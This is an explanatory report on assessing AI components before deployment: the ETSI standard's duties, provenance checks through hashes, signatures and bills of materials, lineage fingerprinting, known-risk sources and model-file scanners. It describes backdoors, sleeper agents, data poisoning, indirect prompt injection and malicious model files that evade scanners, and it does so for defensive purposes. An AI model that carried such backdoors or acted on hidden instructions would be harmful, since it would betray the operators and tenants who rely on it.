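# Assessing the risks of AI system components before use: provenance, known risks and evaluation across model states

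## What an AI component is and what an assessment before use must cover

An AI component is any separately made part of an AI system: a model, an adapter (a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour), a dataset, a software library, or a connection to a tool such as an email service. Most organisations that use AI get these parts from someone else. They download a model or rent access to one, install the libraries that run it, and link it to their own records. Assessing a component before use means finding out what it is and what could go wrong with it in the planned setting, then deciding whether to accept it. The practice comes from software security, where careful buyers have long checked the packages they install. Assessing AI components is newer and less settled, and much of the difficulty is that a buyer can learn little about a model by looking at it.

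### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell access to the model over a network connection (an API). The system operator is the organisation that uses a model or AI system in its own setting and is responsible for it there. Much of this section refers to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The standard extends the operator's role to any organisation responsible for deploying or maintaining a model within its infrastructure. It defines a developer as whoever creates or adapts the model or system, and one organisation can be both developer and operator.

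ETSI doesn't define threat, vulnerability, likelihood or severity, so this section uses their ordinary meanings in security work. A threat is anything that could cause harm through the system. People usually mean an attacker, but accidents and careless updates count too. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed. If a stranger emails hidden instructions to a company's AI assistant, the stranger is the threat, and the assistant's tendency to act on instructions in any text it receives is the vulnerability. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses. Severity is how bad the harm would be for the people it affects. Risk combines likelihood and severity. With decent numbers for both, an assessor can multiply them for each way a component could fail and add up the results. Such numbers are rare, so most assessors rank risks as high, medium or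 low.

ETSI defines risk assessment as identifying, analysing and mitigating threats to "the security or functionality of an AI system". Read strictly, this is narrow. A chatbot that misinforms someone about an eviction notice harms that person even though the system's security is intact. The companion document, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is broader. It counts damage to health, property or the environment and interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm, and notes that, under product safety rules, AI security risks include those that can lead to such harm. An assessment that considers only attackers would miss many of these risks.

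### How a learned model differs from a software library

The usual ways of checking a software library do not work well for a model. An ordinary library comes with a description of what each function should return, and anyone who doubts the description can often read the source code.

Nobody can fully specify what a chat model should answer, because people might type anything. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a message of only twenty fragments can take about 10^94 forms. Most of those are gibberish, but an attacker can send gibberish. Testers can therefore try only a sample of the possible inputs. Software libraries also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but unlike with a chat model, a reader can follow a library's code branch by branch and argue that whole classes of input behave alike.

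A model has little code to review. The weights come with a fairly short program that runs the model, and that program can be identical for a harmless model and for one trained to leak customer data. The difference is in the weights, which are billions of numbers. Researchers can recover part of what those numbers represent, which helps, but this falls far short of reviewing ordinary code, where a reviewer can find the line that copies passwords to a remote server.

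A model can also do many things that the system using it doesn't need. One that a company installs to answer questions about deliveries can probably also write code, translate Portuguese and draft a convincing letter from a bank. Software libraries have unused functions too, but the programmer never calls them, whereas users of a chat model can reach all its capabilities through the same text box. ETSI warns in the guide that large models contain general-purpose functionality, and tells users to mitigate or otherwise manage the resulting risks. It gives the example of a model that accepts both images and text in a system that only needs text. The threat analysis should still cover what happens if someone submits an image.

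When it announced the standard, ETSI (2026) named further risks that set AI apart from traditional software. They include data poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in the training data, and indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack described above.

### What the European standard requires

The standard, EN 304 223, contains 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal. It is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which already contained the three duties below in the same words. ETSI adopted the European version on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption does not make the standard law. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it within weeks, and the entry for EVS's *Baseline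 Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no directive or regulation behind it. The word "shall" in all three duties marks a requirement for those who choose to follow the standard or whose customers insist on it.

Provision 5.1.2-4, the general one, requires a developer or system operator that uses an external component to carry out an AI security risk assessment and due diligence, which means checking the component and its supplier before relying on either. The process should fit the organisation's existing software development processes and must address risks specific to AI. The provision has no size threshold, so it covers a small text-processing library as well as a large model. It seems to be written for organisations that already have software development processes. A software company has code review and a list of approved packages, but a charity that buys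 in all its technology may have only a procurement form and would have to write the process first.

Provision 5.2.3-2 covers models and components that are "not well-documented or secured". A system operator may still use one, but must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier existed. The sub-provisions also require mitigating controls, a risk assessment linked to that component, and sharing the documentation, including the justification and the controls, with end-users in an accessible form. Only the risk assessment repeats an earlier requirement, since 5.1.2-4 already requires one for every external component.

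Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and system operators who plan to use a released model to run evaluations on it again. It does not specify whose evaluations ETSI means. They could be the developer's published tests, which the operator would repeat to see whether the results hold, or the operator's own tests, run again at each release. Only repeating the developer's tests would reveal whether its published scores are wrong.

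### How the duty differs between organisations

ETSI's May 2025 guide suggests measures for each provision, but an organisation can meet the provisions in other ways. The guide predates the European standard and comments on an earlier ETSI text, but the wording of these three duties is the same in both. The UK government commissioned the first version, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, from the security architect John Sotiropoulos, who wrote it for charities, local authorities and other non-profit bodies as well as large companies.

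The central advice on external components is to require a risk assessment before anyone can use them. The assessment should cover provenance (who made the component, from what, and what has happened to it since), known risks and, where personal data is involved, a data protection impact assessment, the procedure in UK data protection law for finding and reducing privacy risks. The guide lists operating systems, libraries, container images (packaged software environments), programming packages, models and datasets as third-party components. For provenance, ETSI recommends approved sources, written records and checksums. In its commentary on a neighbouring provision about the permissions an AI system receives on other systems, it also asks for evaluations and for the assessment to cover "all possible model states". A state is one combination of weights, configuration and context.

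The guide then applies each provision to four example organisations.

| Organisation | Before using a component | If the component is poorly documented | Re-running evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app, built on a rented model | Review documentation and known vulnerabilities; scan software packages; consult published benchmarks or test the model independently | Justify the choice with benchmarks; try hostile inputs; limit request rates; monitor for unexpected behaviour | Consult outside evaluations or run independent tests at major upgrades |
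| Fraud detection company, which trains an open-access model further | As above, plus scans for malicious code in the model file, an internal store of approved components, and alerts about changes | Compare with other models; scan and attack the model; begin with low-risk cases; contract former members of its development team to help with testing | Run the company's own test suite, for example when the law widens the definition of a suspicious transaction |
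| Provider of a large model that handles text, audio and images | As above, plus the smaller models used in training or search; check outside datasets for copyright, privacy, bias and ethical problems | Try the component in an isolated environment; log what happens | Run the test suite on each new release |
| Small developer of an open-access model | Automate the scans; take datasets only from reputable sources; use tools to detect bias, personal data and copyright problems | Add a second layer of protection; record the risks where users can read them | Run test suites for major releases and changes |

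The amount of work grows as an organisation works more directly with a model's weights. The chatbot company never holds the model file, so it has no file to scan. The fraud detection company does, and has to guard against serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model so that it runs when the file is loaded. The large provider is also responsible for the data it trains on. Despite its size, the small developer gets much the same list as the large one, with more automation and a wiki page in place of a governance board.

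Two of the examples deserve some scepticism. In the one on poorly documented components, a fraud detection company adopts a model from a public hub, although the model has no documentation and its developer can supply no details. The company's written justification is that the model raises fewer false alarms than any rival. This explains why the company wants the model but has little bearing on whether it is safe. All the protection comes from the accompanying controls, above all the staged start on low-risk cases. An organisation that copied the justification but cut back on the controls would document its decision without reducing its risk.

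The other is the chatbot company's duty to re-run evaluations, which the guide allows it to meet by consulting someone else's. This is hard to reconcile with the standard, which states that the operator shall re-run them. ETSI's leniency is understandable, because a small retailer cannot test a frontier model from scratch. But a published result only helps if it concerns the same model in roughly the same use, and the guide does not state that condition explicitly.

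### The eight-agency guidance

A second reference point is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency publishes jointly with agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first appeared in October 2025, and the partners revised it in March 2026. According to its summary of changes, the additions include advice on quarantining outside data before use and on testing whether models behave as expected.

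The agencies divide the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Their list covers lower layers than ETSI's, including specialised processors and the drivers that run them. ETSI states duties, whereas the agencies attach a key question to each of ten risks and suggest that buyers use the material to shape what they ask of vendors. For models, the questions include how the organisation verifies "that a saved model is not compromised", how it knows that nobody has maliciously modified the model, and how it can be sure the weights hide no malware. For software, the question is whether libraries and other dependencies introduce vulnerabilities. A buyer with no security staff could put most of these questions to a supplier right away, but would find it harder to use the ETSI provisions like this. A supplier may still answer poorly, and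 the agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures come first.

They advise testing performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and treating any departure from the expected results as a possible sign of poisoning or of drift, meaning gradual change in performance. They also caution that the reference data must itself be trustworthy, since a comparison against corrupted data proves nothing.

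A test of expected behaviour shows only whether the model does what the buyer expects on the inputs the buyer tried. The agencies' list of risks includes backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears and perform normally the rest of the time. A model with a backdoor will pass any such test that doesn't include the trigger. The agencies suggest other measures that partly address this gap, including tools that simulate attacks and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, although monitoring starts only after the buyer has decided to use the model.

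Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reported guidance that organisations adopting downloadable models should first verify a model's origin, then test it, and add their own safety controls. Serialisation attacks are one good reason to verify origin before testing, because loading a malicious file to test it runs the attacker's code.

### A housing association chooses its components

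In an invented case, a housing association that lets about 9,000 homes wants an assistant to answer tenants' questions about rent, repairs and their tenancies. It expects 3,000 conversations a month. It is considering building the system around a chat model that anyone can download. A third party made this version by fine-tuning the original developer's published model (training it further on a smaller set of data) for customer service. The third party also compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, which lets it run on a single modest machine.

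The association would use the model with an embedding model, which turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that the system can find passages with similar meanings, and an inference library, which loads the weights and generates replies. Outside suppliers would also provide five tools, one each for searching the association's policy documents, reading tenancy records, logging repair requests, booking appointments and sending email. Provision 5.1.2-4 applies to each of the eight external components, including the model.

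The association is a system operator, the group in which the UK government puts organisations that only use third-party AI components. It might also be a developer, because the government expects organisations that create an AI system for their own use to count as developers, and joining eight parts into an assistant could qualify. The three duties apply either way, because all of them bind system operators.

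The association is harder to match to one of ETSI's four organisations. Its purpose is similar to that of the chatbot company, whose variants include a local council that helps residents with planning applications, but its method is closer to the fraud detection company's because it would hold the model file on its own machine and need to scan it. The lenient reading of provision 5.2.3-3 does not help much either, because any test results the original developer published describe the model before the third party changed it.

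The tenancy records call for a data protection impact assessment. Assessing each part separately would be misleading here, since the chat model on its own needs no access to tenants' files and the email tool only sends what it receives. The risk arises when one assistant can both read a record and send a message. For integrations like these, ETSI advises asking what would happen if the system used them in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose, and giving a security specialist the full list of permissions to consider. In the association's case, the specialist might identify an extremely severe harm, such as an email that sends a tenant's new address to the violent former partner she moved to escape.

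To estimate likelihood, suppose that one conversation in 10,000 ends with somebody's details being emailed to the wrong person. A year of 36,000 conversations would then produce 3.6 such emails on average, and if the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^36,000, or about 97%. If staff review each email before it is sent and catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, the model makes as many errors as before, but the expected number of wrong emails sent falls to 0.36 a year and the chance of at least one falls to about 30%.

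## Provenance: establishing what the component is and where it came from

A provenance check establishes which files an organisation has, who released them and what went into them. The assessor identifies the publisher and the exact version, computes a hash of each file and compares it with the published one, and verifies the publisher's signature. They then record the component's lineage, meaning the chain of earlier models it was derived from, and store an approved copy. The file checks take little effort and their results are nearly certain. It is much harder to determine how a model was trained and on what data, and often the only evidence is the maker's own account.

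### Publisher, version and hash

A model's name does not reliably identify it. Anyone can upload a model to a public hub under a name that differs from a famous one by a hyphen, and a publisher can replace a model's files while keeping the same name. The assessor should therefore record the publishing account, the web address and the exact revision, and download that revision rather than the latest one. For a rented model, the assessor can record only the provider, the version label, the date, and any promise not to change the model behind the label.

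A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. The same contents always give the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible values, so two different files will not share a hash by accident, and nobody has published a practical way to create two files that do.

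If a downloaded file's hash matches the published hash, the file is bit-for-bit identical to the published one. This precision matters for models. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a hidden payload in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Such an edit would change the hash, although a buyer who compared a few hundred answers from the original and edited models might not notice a difference.

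Hashing is safe even if the file contains malicious code, because the hashing program reads the bytes without running them. An ordinary computer can hash a 4-gigabyte file, about the size of a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, in under a minute.

If the published hash appears on the same page as the download, a match rules out little more than a damaged download, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A hash from the developer's own website is better evidence when the file is hosted elsewhere.

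### Manifests and signatures

A model usually arrives as several files, including the weights, settings and a tokeniser, which cuts text into the fragments that the model processes. A change to any of these files can alter the model's behaviour. A manifest lists all the files with the hash of each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over the whole manifest. If each file were signed separately, buyers would have more signatures to check and the files could become inconsistent with one another.

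A digital signature ties the manifest to its signer. The signer has a secret private key and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. A program computes the signature from the manifest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest, but it is infeasible to produce a matching signature without the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The signature and a manifest of file hashes are stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. The buyer's program checks the signature, then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest, and verification fails if any file differs.

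The buyer also has to know whose signature to expect. The format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, so an attacker can tamper with a model and sign the result with their own key, and that signature will be valid.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives an example of the procedure. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command to verify the signature. The model and the certificate both come from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so a careful buyer would compare the certificate with a copy obtained some other way. One of the signed models NVIDIA shows is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Verifying its signature against NVIDIA's certificate proves that NVIDIA released those files, but not that they match what Meta released.

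A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not what was in the training data or whether the model is safe. A publisher that unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will still sign it.

Signing eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model only if the producer signs, the buyer checks for the right signer, and nobody has stolen the key, so CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing eliminates this risk completely. CoSAI does recognise that keys can be stolen and suggests short-lived certificates as a remedy. It also warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points.

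Besides signing files, publishers can sign statements about a model, such as which process and inputs produced it or what score it reached on a benchmark. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be false, but a buyer who discovers this will know who is responsible.

CoSAI recommends that buyers verify the files right after download and again just before loading them. The second check is easier if they keep the approved files in a store that few people can write to and record the files' hashes. They can also let their systems load components only from that store, so that changes on the public hub have no effect until someone assesses the new version.

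### Why provenance comes before testing

The guidance mentioned earlier comes from a white paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic reports that the paper recommends that organisations "establish provenance before behavior", using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file received is the one originally published. The paper recommends this order because tests can show how a file behaves but cannot establish what it is. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

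A more mundane reason for this order is that test results apply only to the file the tester ran. Without a record of that file's hash, nobody can later show that the model in use is the one that passed.

If a model has no signature, recording an open risk is milder than rejecting the model and is probably the only workable response at present. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin or later changes. However, staff may copy the same line into every assessment. The entry is more useful if it also names the person who accepted the risk and the evidence that would close it.

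### What a bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a system, with their versions and sources. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean on GitHub, distinguishes signatures from build records, which describe how someone made a model, and from bills of materials, which list what it contains.

For a model, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, suggest recording:

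- the base checkpoints (saved weights from which further training began), any merges with other models, and the method of derivation
- the major datasets, and any models that generated synthetic data
- any teacher models, whose answers the new model learned to imitate, and reward models, which scored its answers during training
- training services and licences
- anyone who keeps access to the model or can update it after deployment.

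CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for software inventories, can both represent models. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023. A model's entry can include a model card, with fields for its task, architecture, training datasets, performance and limitations, and a separate "pedigree" field for its ancestors. SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets with version 3.0 in 2024. It gives each model and dataset its own entry and connects them with named relationships, such as "trained on" or "descendant of". A fine-tuned model could therefore be recorded as one CycloneDX component with its parent in the pedigree field, or as an SPDX entry linked to its parent's entry. SPDX makes it easier to trace one dataset through many models, while CycloneDX keeps most of the facts about a model together.

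Both bill-of-materials formats leave most of the AI fields optional, so a valid file can contain little more than a name and a licence. Validating a file against either format also doesn't show whether its entries are true.

The underlying records are often poor. Hugging Face, the largest public hub, hosts more than 2 million models, and Help Net Security warns that a model card may claim the publisher trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. Organisations also rarely record what they change after downloading a model. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026), in *Tiny model, full provenance*, describe the usual answer to questions about a model's training data and licences as "a shrug with a bibliography", and add that the licensing information is often missing, wrong or impossible to verify. It therefore helps to mark each entry in a bill of materials as checked, stated by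 the publisher but unchecked, or unknown.

### Testing lineage from weights and outputs

When the documents are missing or doubtful, an assessor can look for signs of ancestry in the model itself. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares two models in two stages. It begins with descriptions of their architecture and, if these are inconclusive, moves on to five properties of the weights:

- the geometry of the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for fragments of text
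- the sizes of those embeddings
- the small normalisation layers, which change little in fine-tuning
- the way the magnitude of the weights varies with depth in the network
- the weights themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers.

The last comparison is the easiest to interpret, because models from separate training runs show almost no correlation on it. The kit combines the five into a score from 0 to 1. It leaves out the tokeniser because many unrelated models share one.

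Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. Precision, the share of reported relationships that were real, was 98.1%, and recall, the share of real relationships the kit found, was 94.6%. These figures are consistent with three missed relationships and one false match. The kit found every relationship that involved ordinary fine-tuning or quantisation. All four errors came from drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers.

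One false match in 56 is a good result for a single comparison. But the kit can also search a database of about 150 base models, and searching all of them at the same error rate would produce two or three false matches. The true number may be lower, since Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, or higher, since 56 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate near 10%. Anyone who finds a match this way should compare the models more closely before relying on it.

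The first stage classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related before loading any weights. Help Net Security points out that modern model families share their architecture and that a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights, so an assessor should look at the weight-based score as well as the verdict.

Some methods need only a model's outputs, so an assessor can try them on a rented model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) lists several, including statistical tests that compare the outputs of two models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a list of possible ancestors, eliminates candidates through a series of tests, and returns those that remain. Its guarantee is

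Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

where M* is the set of true ancestors on the list, M̂ is the set returned, and α is an error level that the assessor chooses. With α = 0.05, the method omits a true ancestor at most 5% of the time. But M̂ may also contain models that are not ancestors. Returning the entire list would satisfy the guarantee, so the result is useful only if M̂ is small. It also can't include an ancestor that the assessor never thought to list.

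Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* treats the direction of descent as a separate problem, to tackle once an assessor knows that the models belong to the same family. Release dates and documentation may settle it.

Developers can add a watermark, a deliberate mark that makes the model easier to identify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can disable watermarks that depend on special text-generation software, but that watermarks in the weights are harder to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that provenance methods are still informative in many cases, even though people can circumvent them.

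### Upstream models behind a country label

People often call a model American or Chinese according to where its publisher is based, which can leave out where its base weights came from. The study by Chang and colleagues, a joint project of Cisco and the company VAIL, shows this with Nemotron, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. Some Nemotron models start from the weights of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own models. Of the 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue, 22 have Qwen base weights, as do 27 of the 46 in VAIL's. All these models therefore have an American publisher, but fewer than half have American base weights.

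NVIDIA documents the models' ancestry, and the researchers used that documentation to sort the models into groups. They wanted to know whether the ancestry remained detectable after further training and release under another name.

For each Nemotron model, Cisco's kit compared weights and found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. VAIL compared how models respond to fixed inputs and found the 100 most similar in a catalogue of 1,159. The researchers then calculated what share of these neighbours were Qwen models.

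| | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of neighbours, for Nemotron models based on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| For Nemotron models based on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| For Nemotron models based on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |

In Cisco's catalogue, Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near Qwen-based Nemotron models as they were overall (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). In VAIL's catalogue, they were 1.89 times as common (1.53 to 2.24). To test the ordering of the three groups, the researchers shuffled the results among them 100,000 times. The p-values were 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL, which implies that at most one shuffle for either catalogue produced an ordering as strong as the real one.

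The pattern is convincing for groups of models but of little use for judging a single model. In Cisco's catalogue, a typical Qwen-based model had about three Qwen models among its 15 neighbours, compared with just under two expected by chance. The share ranged from 7% to 33% both for Qwen-based models and for those based on NVIDIA's weights. At least one Qwen-based model in VAIL's catalogue had no Qwen neighbours at all. A buyer who wants to know whether one model descends from another should compare the two directly.

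VAIL's method also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models based on NVIDIA's own weights. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, but the researchers could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

In another example, Composer 2, from the American coding company Cursor, builds partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese startup. An organisation that wants to exclude models by country of origin would have to decide whether that means the country of the publisher, the weights or the company that runs the service. Cisco recommends asking vendors for evidence about base checkpoints, datasets, teacher models and access after release, and using fingerprints when the answers are incomplete. Lineage records also help if someone finds a backdoor in an upstream model because, unlike a list sorted by publisher, they show which other models need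 checking.

### Records of training data

A signed model with a known parent may still have been trained on bad data. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest for training data, much like the one for model files. The manifest should list each source and its exact version, where the data came from, checksums, the amount of text, and any processing before training. Developers should also protect their record of how the sources are mixed, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums, since changing these proportions can change the model. The same records should cover the data for fine-tuning and validation.

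With such a manifest, a developer can show that nobody changed the data after recording it, but the data may already have been bad. Attackers can put material on web pages for developers to collect, and a checksum recorded afterwards will match the poisoned data. Each planted example may look harmless, and the bad behaviour may appear only after training, when the model receives a particular input. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

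Reading the data is not a reliable way to find poisoning either. Suppose 50 of the 20,000 conversations in a fine-tuning dataset are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 200 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and may not recognise it. Most buyers never see the dataset. But if the poisoning is discovered later, the developer can use a good manifest to find out which models were trained on that version of the data.

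### Tracing the housing association's model

Suppose the original developer of the housing association's chat model signs its releases, but the third party that fine-tuned and compressed the model does not. The third party's page names the original model, mentions extra training on "customer-service conversations" and gives a hash for the compressed file. The association can check only some of the steps between the original model and its own copy.

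| Step | Available evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the original model | Valid signature from the expected signer | Verified |
| The third party starts from that model | The third party's statement; a comparison of the weights | Supported, but not proved |
| The third party fine-tunes it | A two-word description of the data | Cannot be verified |
| The third party compresses it to 4 bits | The third party's statement; the uncompressed weights are not public | Method cannot be verified |
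| The association downloads the compressed file | Hash matches the one on the hub | File is identical; the publisher's identity depends on the hub account |
| The association runs its approved copy | Hash matches its own record | Verified each time the model loads |

The developer's signature covers only the original files, so it can't verify the new file the third party released. CoSAI expects anyone who alters a model to sign the result, but nobody has signed this one.

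Comparing the weights is still worthwhile. The association has to unpack the compressed weights into approximate full-size values, but Cisco's kit did well on both fine-tuned and quantised models. A high score would support the claim about the original model. It would not show what the third party taught the model, since a clean copy and a poisoned copy would probably both match the original.

If the third party published the fine-tuned weights and the exact software and settings used to compress them, the association could verify the compression step by repeating it and comparing hashes. This would work with many compression methods because they produce the same result every time. Repeating the fine-tuning would be less conclusive, even with the full dataset, because small differences in hardware and the order of calculations usually lead to slightly different weights.

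The association therefore records the missing signature and the unknown training data as open risks, and asks the third party for a signed release, the uncompressed weights and a list of datasets. If it gets no reply, it could compress the original model itself. It could then trace the model back to the developer's release through a verified chain, but the model would lack the customer-service training.

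The embedding model and the inference library go through the same file checks, and the association can set its package installer to reject a library whose hash differs from the recorded one. If suppliers run the five tools on their own servers, the association has no files to hash, but it can instead record each tool's supplier and version and have the contract require suppliers to give notice of changes to the tools.

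## Known risks: finding what is already recorded about a component

Once an organisation knows which files and versions it has, it can look up the weaknesses and harmful behaviours that others have found in them. These are the component's known risks, and they are recorded in several kinds of source.

| Source | What it records | How to search it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases, such as CVE, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and OSV | Flaws in particular versions of software | By package and version |
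| Security advisories from a library's maintainers | The same flaws, often sooner, with the version that fixes them | On the project's own page |
| Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database | Harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, mostly from news reports | By type of use, since reports rarely name a model version |
| MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE | Methods of attacking AI systems, with case studies | By what the planned system can do |
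| Model cards and system cards | The developer's own account of a model, or of a whole product | By exact version |
| Published safety evaluations | Test results from the developer or outsiders | By version, then by language and use |

Searching for known risks is quick and fairly dependable for software. There is often nothing recorded about a model's behaviour, and the assessor then has to work out whether anybody has looked for problems.

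### Model files that run code

Serialisation attacks are possible because loading some model formats can run code. The best known of these formats is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, one of which makes the loader call a named function. A normal model file uses this instruction to rebuild a table of numbers, but a malicious file can use it to run system commands with all the permissions of the program that loaded the model.

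Weights-only formats such as safetensors and GGUF remove this route because they have no instruction for calling a function. They store numbers, with names, dimensions and some descriptive text, and the buyer's own software supplies the program that uses the numbers. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, can similarly be set to accept only numbers and simple data types when it loads pickle files.

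Other formats describe a complete model as data, but loading them can still be unsafe. If the loader builds whatever a text configuration file names, an attacker can name something harmful in that file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loading methods advertised as secure and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities. Each let an attacker run code of their choice, and some defeated the "safe mode" of Keras, another model-building library.

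Even a weights-only file has to be read by a program, and that program can have bugs. GGUF files often include a chat template, a small script that formats a conversation the way the model expects. Before version 0.2.72, released in May 2024, the llama-cpp-python library ran these templates without restriction, so a template could execute commands on the user's machine. The flaw is CVE-2024-34359, and updating the library fixes it.

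### What file scanners catch

Most scanners read a file without loading it, list the functions it would call and compare them with a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can evade these scanners by choosing an unlisted function that does the same job, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't open. The alternative is to load the model in isolation and watch what it does to the machine. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents a tool of this kind, ModelShield, and compares it with four ordinary scanners. The tests used an existing set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, then 41 malicious models from Hugging Face.

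| Scanner | Malicious test files found (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) | Malicious Hugging Face models found (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 | 38 (93%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 | 41 (100%) |

The last column favors ModelShield because ModelShield itself found those 41 models, in a scan of 105,000 uploads from March to May 2026, and any it missed aren't counted. A better guide is a subset of 10,000 models on which the researchers ran all four ordinary scanners and inspected every model flagged. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. Since only about 1.4% of the flagged models were malicious, an assessor who sees a flag should investigate before rejecting the model.

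ModelShield's poor score on the test set overstates its weakness, because 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when run, and most of those just printed a message. A more serious limit is that it can only detect what happens during the test, so it would miss harmful code that is triggered only by a certain date or input.

The drop in PickleScan's score, from 94% to 56%, matters more because Hugging Face uses PickleScan on uploads. Ali and Case attribute it to functions missing from the scanner's list and file types it can't open. On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a model that opened a connection to the attacker's machine and gave the attacker a command line. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. The page described a model needing about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10 kilobytes, so checking the file size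 would have revealed the mismatch. Another malicious upload posed as an adapter.

Scanning also differs between hubs. Digregorio and colleagues note that Hugging Face checks every upload for malware and runs extra checks on pickle files, whereas Kaggle does not publicly document either kind of scan for models that users upload. An assessor should therefore find out whether a scanner ran, which one, and whether it handles the file format. It is simpler to insist on weights-only files where they exist, and to scan and isolate the rest. Finding hidden behaviour in the weights takes other methods, because none of these scanners check for it.

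### Software advisories

The libraries that load and serve models have ordinary software bugs, and the usual vulnerability databases cover them. The CVE programme gives each publicly reported flaw a number. The NVD, run by the US standards institute NIST, lists the same flaws and has traditionally added severity scores and the products affected. OSV organises advisories by package and version, so a program can check all of an organisation's installed software against it.

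A useful advisory gives the affected versions, the first fixed version and the conditions an attacker needs. Those conditions often matter more than the severity score. For example, a critical flaw in a library's web interface matters little to an organisation that never turns the interface on, while a moderate flaw in the code that reads model files affects everyone who uses the library to load them.

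The databases are under strain, with CVE disclosures passing 100,000 in 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026). NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add details only to priority entries and list the rest without them. According to The Hacker News (2026), priority goes to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the US government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. A flaw in a small AI library could easily fall outside all three groups, in which case a missing NIST score means only that NIST hasn't assessed it.

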